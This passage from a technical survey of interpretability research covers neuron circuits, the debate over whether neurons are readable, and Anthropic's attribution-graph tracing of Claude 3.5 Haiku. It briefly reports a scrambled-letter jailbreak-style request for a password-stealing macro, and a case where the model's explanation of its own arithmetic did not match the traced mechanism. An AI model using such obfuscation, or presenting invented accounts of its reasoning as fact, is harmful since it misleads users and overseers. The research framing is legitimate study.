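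importance(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here m is the difference between the two verbs' scores, and the last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set every other neuron to its average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

Using activations instead of output entries made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, which brought neurons close to SAE features. A better way of computing the gradient, called RelP, closed the rest of the gap. The usual method averages gradients at many points between the two sentences and is noisy in deep networks. RelP holds attention shares and certain other quantities fixed at their values for the actual sentence, so a single pass through a simplified model is enough. With RelP, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in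 Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and around a hundred were enough to control the behaviour. But among the thousand highest-ranked neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections, a tenth of the candidates, to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

The group also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its method picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer, so no visible effect supported at least one of the labels. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

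On the task of choosing between two forms of one verb, a circuit of neurons is as small and as faithful as a circuit of SAE features, and it does not need a second network with errors of its own. *MIB* had earlier found that SAE features did no better than neurons at locating a variable. The result does not show that language models run on circuits of a hundred neurons, because the test covered only this one choice and the neurons outside the circuit kept their average values, which preserve everything the sentences have in common.

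Arora and colleagues also caution that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They had to pick 23 out of 257 to explain the Texas example. For behaviour more complicated than agreement or a two-step question, a list of individually meaningful neurons may explain little without some way to group them.

### InceptionV1 again

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in October 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the field's founding examples, and that most neurons in current models are understandable as they stand. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

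Part of the argument is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same images, but with ordinary architectural improvements of the kind engineers later adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had several neurons for specific cars instead.

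Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated features, but Cammarata's small networks merged related ones. The retrained network is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size, trained on the same data, doesn't have to be unreadable. It is weaker evidence about the original, which is a different network. For the original, Cammarata relies on retraining the old architecture and watching its least readable neurons develop. These neurons seemed to pick up things related to what they already detected.

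The well-known neuron 4e:55 is also reinterpreted as a detector of V shapes, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. A fox's pointed face, flames, the tapered front of a car and the jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. Earlier researchers missed this because a program that searches for the image that most activates a neuron takes shortcuts, and ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that fur and whiskers appeared in the results. Cammarata's group made the search follow the activations of real photographs more closely and also looked at what inhibits the neuron most.

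An older explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, describes a sensible test for such readings. If a cat-and-car neuron detected a shared property such as sleekness, other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. The explainer reports that researchers tried this and found that only cats and cars did. But foxes and flames also appear to activate the neuron, as the V-shape reading predicts, so one of the two accounts must be wrong about what activates it. A broad label carries some risk because a willing viewer can find a V in many pictures, so the round shapes that switch the neuron off are valuable evidence. Testing it on drawn V shapes of varying angle, like the drawn curves used on 3b:379, would provide even better evidence.

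In the car circuit, the supposed dog neurons turn out to detect any object that faces the camera squarely and looks the same on both sides. They signal that the car is seen from the front, and this signal goes to the neurons that classify cars and to those that classify dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly represents "car". This is the strongest objection to the original interpretation, because storing a feature in a combination is useless unless something retrieves it. Cammarata and Olah had found only one circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

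### Branching neurons

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition for explaining why some neurons seem to detect several unrelated things. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated things.

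Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so a researcher learns nothing from the grouping. Recursive generalization instead adds things related to what the neuron already responds to, and a researcher can hope to follow the links. But short steps can connect almost anything. In the Chinese account's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. A chain made up afterwards would be weak evidence. Supporting the hypothesis requires records of neurons during training that show the offshoots appearing in the claimed order, and Cammarata reports having watched this happen.

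### Reading neurons in current language models

Neurons in most current language models have a more complicated activation function than the ReLU. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

SiLU's output is close to zero when g · x is well below zero and close to g · x when g · x is well above zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second sum sets the sign of the activation, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and interprets them separately, much as if they were two neurons.

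In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project on automatic explanation, which Cammarata also started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

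Better tools explain some of the gap. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until somebody noticed that it often fires when the next word is going to be "boat". A tool that analyzed only earlier words had missed this. Some of the gap also comes from how one defines a neuron's function. Cammarata says the share depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. At weak activations, the Titanic neuron also responds to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting these as related is reasonable, but a stricter judge would arrive at a lower number, so the 90 percent is best taken as a rough impression.

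*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata worked on, replaces the impression with measurements. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. They asked whether a neuron's strong activations are the ones that matter, whether the neuron has only a few roles, and whether a description of it predicts anything.

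For the first, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. Whether that counts as modest depends on the use. Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, error is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so training with a little over half the compute would raise error by about the same amount. Most of what the model does survives, but a rare ability could disappear without much effect on the average error.

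Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. This method is better than judging by how similar the texts look, because two passages with nothing obvious in common may involve the same computation. Some neurons were still polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

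The third part used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, which a separate judge model then had to put to work:

- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the activation token by token. Where the neuron was highly active, putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
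- **Synthesis.** The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy, because even a vague description would do well at telling a passage about Colorado from a random one. Simulation and synthesis are much harder, because the description must specify how strongly a neuron fires or what would make it fire harder. All three results are about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found throughout that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better a description fits.

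### What a neuron writes

Most attempts to label a neuron begin with the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) begins instead with the neuron's output. It points out that a neuron's effect on the residual stream is always its activation multiplied by the same fixed vector, so a neuron can respond to a confusing variety of inputs and still have one kind of effect.

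Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in text about a password-cracking program and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron. But in both cases it raises the score of "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is John. An automatic description based on its inputs did not mention the name.

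Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to see what a neuron's vector means to later layers. This tool measures how small changes at one layer affect the model's later output, averages the measurements over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to translate a vector into tokens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Another reason for doubting neurons had been that a vector's meaning might change from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

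The 1 percent figure depends on the lens, which reports concepts that a token can express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey say that some positions add noise to the average, and they have developed a more reliable version. The figure could miss a second meaning that the lens translates badly.

On facts, the result is mixed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. So facts really are spread out, as critics of neurons had maintained, but over parts that a person can read. (A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tries neurons out in safety work.)

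*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings with the toy models. Linsefors believes that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer entries than the layers have neurons, and it must carry messages between all the layers, so it has a much greater need to compress. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into separately useful pieces and finds fewer working pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If this is right, the pentagon describes the stream fairly well, but it was a mistake to apply it to neurons. SAEs trained on the stream would still be useful, since the stream has no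 neurons to read.

Changes in architecture may also have helped. Potts suggests that gated activation functions made MLP layers something like an SAE, which reduced the need for a separate one. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar and add that a mixture of experts enforces sparsity by design. The 2023 and 2026 results may therefore disagree partly because they come from different networks. The one-layer model whose median neuron scored 0 had only 512 neurons to handle all its text, and they were plain ReLU neurons.

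### Objections to the clean picture

The essay and objections to it spread quickly. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports Nanda's complaint that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

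Potts can't be dismissed as a defender of SAEs, and thinks well of the evidence from Arora and colleagues. The objection is better understood as a claim that interpreting each part of a network doesn't explain the whole, just as a programmer can know what every instruction in a binary does without knowing what the program is for.

Some of that distance can be measured. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in prediction error at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

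| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study did not test whether single neurons are readable, but it indicates how much there would be to read. If every neuron that the largest Gemma model needs had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would total nearly three million words. Subject-verb agreement takes only a hundred neurons because they only have to influence one choice, while the neurons counted here have to support the model's whole prediction.

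In the same study, inneratom-ai corrects the main figure from Tigges and colleagues. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12 percent were enough. Neurons still look sparse, but less so than first reported.

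Neurons in a mixture of experts can look selective because the router sorts the tokens before they reach an expert. A neuron that receives only legal text, for example, will look specialised in legal text. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

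The results may also depend on which texts the tests used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions what was in Goodfire's collection, because people most want interpretability for situations that nobody anticipated. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on jailbreaks, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, or patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The BERT neuron whose meaning seemed to change with the dataset is a reason to take this concern seriously. Goodfire's synthesis test partly addresses it by using new text from outside the collection, but that text was written to fit the description, and the concern is about text that does not fit it.

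Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it gains if customers believe that models can be read. Its interests are mixed, though, because in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, the host credits the company with disentangling superposition, which Cammarata now considers the wrong diagnosis for neurons. Results from outside Goodfire, at Transluce and Anthropic, support the more modest claim that neurons are usable units. The 90 percent figure rests on Goodfire's own preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

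## Tracing a production model's computation on one prompt

The studies of GPT-2 small and Chinchilla started with a behaviour and used many similar prompts to find the components behind it. Anthropic's circuit tracing starts with a single prompt and works backwards from the token the model produced. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method in March. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same day, reported the results of applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Both papers predate the 2026 case for neurons and build their circuits from learned features.

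### Building a readable stand-in

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations but does not show how the next MLP layer turns them into others. A transcoder covers that step. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

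a<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> x<sup>ℓ</sup>)

ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>k→ℓ</sup> a<sup>k</sup>

Here x<sup>ℓ</sup> is the stream at layer ℓ, a<sup>ℓ</sup> holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any input below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training loss combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

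Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder used only features in the first layer. But the shorter graph may misrepresent the original model, because it does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, as they do in the per-layer graph.

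Once the transcoder is ready, tracing a prompt takes seven steps:

1. Put the transcoder's features in place of the model's MLP layers. This gives the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention shares and the factors by which it rescales the stream, and hold them fixed.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. On this prompt, the outputs now match the original model's exactly.
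4. Calculate how much each input token, active feature and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Prune whatever has little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
7. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention shares and rescaling factors makes the fourth step simple, because every contribution to a feature's total is then linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

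A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s→t</sub>, with w<sub>s→t</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> (d<sub>s</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>)<sup>T</sup> J<sub>ℓ</sub> e<sub>t</sub>

The source has activation a<sub>s</sub> and writes the direction d<sub>s</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> at layer ℓ, and the target reads the direction e<sub>t</sub>. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> combines all routes from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

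Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and an error term subtracts 0.2, the Texas feature's total input is 1.5. The feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show where their contributions come from.

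Pruning has to account for indirect effects, so the researchers add up influence along paths of every length. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale the edges into each node to sum to one. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights, A + A<sup>2</sup> + A<sup>3</sup> + … adds up the paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, most of which are left out of the simplified diagrams in the two papers.

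The interventions in the last step are a weaker check than they look. Lindsey and colleagues keep attention fixed here too, so suppressing one feature almost automatically weakens any feature it feeds directly. Only the indirect effects on later features and the output really test the graph. The researchers also tended to choose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero was not enough. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and they gave the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

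### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. There are only 10,000 such prompts with numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could record exactly which sums activate each feature. The graph contains separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
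| Look up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A 6 plus a 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

The lookup stage is necessary because no single step can produce a feature for "the sum is 5". Before the threshold is applied, a feature's total is the sum of one contribution from each number, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also have a positive total for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

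When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, although the same pattern would have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The two paths are clearly separate, but the exact answer after an intervention is less predictable.

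Better evidence for the lookup features comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last two digits are again 36 + 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

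Without the complete set of sums, the researchers would have got some labels wrong. From ordinary text, they had taken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that means "the sum ends in 5". Most features in a language model have no equivalent of the 10,000 prompts, so their labels are probably less exact. (Claude's own description of its method, carrying the 1 as children learn to do, does not match the graph.)

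### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", where they activated features for comparisons, so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

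When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the matching word 70 percent of the time. For example, the model continued a poem about rain with "And all the world is wet and green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. If the features only raised a word's score wherever they were active, adding them later in the line should have worked too.

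They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not always plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar mechanisms in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as planning only if a representation of a future word caused the model to produce that word and also shaped the text leading up to it.

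One test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over "a" requires some information about the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and it did worse when its features for the planned noun were set to zero. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models failed more often, but strengthening the same kind of features fivefold greatly improved their answers. On couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they did not adapt the rest of the line to it. A model can evidently write rhymes without planning them the way Claude did in the carrot poem.

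### Recognising a name

Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, because features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate them. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress this default and allow Claude to answer.

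If this explanation is right, activating the "known answer" features for Batkin should make the model invent an answer. When the researchers did this, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and the successful interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activations. The researchers take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism.

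The same circuit may explain a real error, in which Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name seems to have switched off the default refusal even though the model lacked the answer.

### How well the replacement matches the original

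Lindsey and colleagues say that their case studies are examples where the method succeeded. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is difficult to quantify precisely. Even for those prompts, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

*Circuit Tracing* contains more systematic measurements, mostly on the 18-layer model. With the largest dictionary, and without error terms or fixed attention, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The test is demanding because an error at any point can disrupt all the computation that follows.

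Two other scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error terms. The completeness score is higher when important nodes get their inputs mainly from features. The replacement score counts only paths that run through features all the way from the prompt to the output. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score should be lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 80 percent of the input at each of two steps, only 64 percent of the two-step paths are free of errors.

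These scores describe the graph, which can be complete and still be wrong about the model. To check the graphs against the model, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and effect in the original model was 0.72, which is good enough for deciding which features to investigate. But the correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, so it does not show whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

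They also made the same changes to the original model and to the replacement with its error terms, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew with each layer after that. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly worse on this test. Long chains in an attribution graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, and adding features may not fix that.

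### Why a head looked where it did

Every graph holds attention fixed, so none shows why the model attended to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, which induction heads explain. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

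Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. An attention score multiplies the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, this gives one term for every pair:

score<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> f<sub>a</sub> g<sub>b</sub> (u<sub>a</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>K</sub> v<sub>b</sub>) + terms for biases and errors

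Features at the current position have activations f and directions u, and features at the earlier position have activations g and directions v. The largest terms show which feature pairs made the head attend to the earlier position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

This second calculation is hard with transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. Anthropic had also developed multitoken transcoders, which imitate attention as well, but Kamath and colleagues found they built up larger errors.

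For "Aunt Sally", the method found two stages much like those in the toy transformers. Some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks Sally as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and in particular to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers prevented a selected set of heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

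In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature at 1945. Weakening that feature on option B and adding it to another option shifted the model's choice. But error terms kept the researchers from finding out how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. The earlier work on Chinchilla had also left out this step.

The researchers also found an unexpected mechanism when they asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question was right, and others when it was wrong. Claude did not clearly work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

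An attention head that checks colours on one prompt may have other functions on other prompts. In 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's behaviour across a wide range of text, partly because heads can look quite different on a narrow dataset.

Other groups have tried replacing the attention layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a large set of small attention units, few of which are active at once, to imitate a layer's heads. Combining these units with transcoders, He and colleagues traced induction through a two-layer transformer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made for Qwen3-1.7B.

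Researchers can also change the model, for example by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that explaining how the resulting model finds the opposite of "large" took five heads, compared with more than forty in the original. As with OpenAI's sparse models, the explanation may not apply to the original network.

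### Errors, silent features and narrow features

Error terms can hide most of a computation. Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for a password-stealing macro. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder had been trained on little text of this kind, which is worrying because people who want to misuse a model are especially likely to write unusual prompts.

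Better transcoders help a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 with the same total budget. In a collection of 2025 studies introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, training GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's final output brought predictions made with the transcoders closer to the model's own, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Training transcoders to match a model's output can therefore make them worse at explaining how the model produced it.

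A graph also contains only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude answers the question about Jordan because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers noticed this by comparing that prompt with the question about Batkin, where those features were active. Such comparisons work well when researchers have already guessed which second prompt to use. For other cases, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active.

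Feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries have narrower features, affects transcoders too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Grouping features by hand helps with this, but it takes a lot of work and loses detail. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work.

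### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution graph records one run of a model, so it can show how Claude adds 36 and 59 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Part of the weight between two transcoder features is the same on every prompt, and this global part could in principle give a more general account. But most global weights are hard to interpret, because millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

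Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out this interference by multiplying the weight V<sub>ij</sub> from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = V<sub>ij</sub> × E[a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>] / E[a<sub>j</sub>]

E is the average over many tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest connections were much easier to interpret after this adjustment. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment therefore removes some of the most important inhibitory connections along with the interference. For addition, the researchers could restrict the analysis to features active on the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections were readable without the adjustment.

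Even the addition circuit may partly reflect the tool used to find it. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The studies introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath warn that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information, not geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see the lookup and trigonometric accounts as largely compatible, with the lookup features as coarse and fine versions of the trigonometric method. The interventions on 36 + 59 support separate paths for size and last digit, but they cannot show whether the model itself uses lookup tables. Anthropic has since studied toy models in which transcoders go wrong, and has tried replacing transcoder features with sparse mixtures of linear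 transforms.

Outside groups have reproduced the method on open models. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions, and participants in an Anthropic fellowship released a public library that supports several small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. By August 2025, people had used the website Neuronpedia to generate more than 7,000 graphs. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were unreadable. Small models tended to have less interesting mechanisms than Claude. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images.

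Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is the most useful of these checks because it applies the method to the later-year task in GPT-2, where researchers already had a circuit for comparison. The method recovered interesting structure with little guidance, but Goodfire saw hints that transcoders may divide the computation differently. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public.

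## Can a model report its own workings?

After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got 95. It replied that it added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The circuit they traced had no carrying step. It computed the last digit and the rough size of the sum on separate paths.

The reply is partly right, since the last-digit path does combine the 6 and the 9. But anyone who believed it would search the model for a carried 1 and have no reason to look for a rough estimate of the total. Claude probably learned the explanation from people, separately from learning to add.

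One sum in one small model can't establish how often this happens. The question is also ambiguous, because people who ask how somebody got an answer often want a method they can follow, and carrying is a good one. The graph is only a partial account of the model, although the interventions support two separate paths. Still, the reply was fluent, came with a correct answer and described a mechanism that the model apparently did not use. Nobody could have discovered this from the conversation alone. Testing whether models can report anything about themselves accurately requires other experiments.

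### Planting a concept

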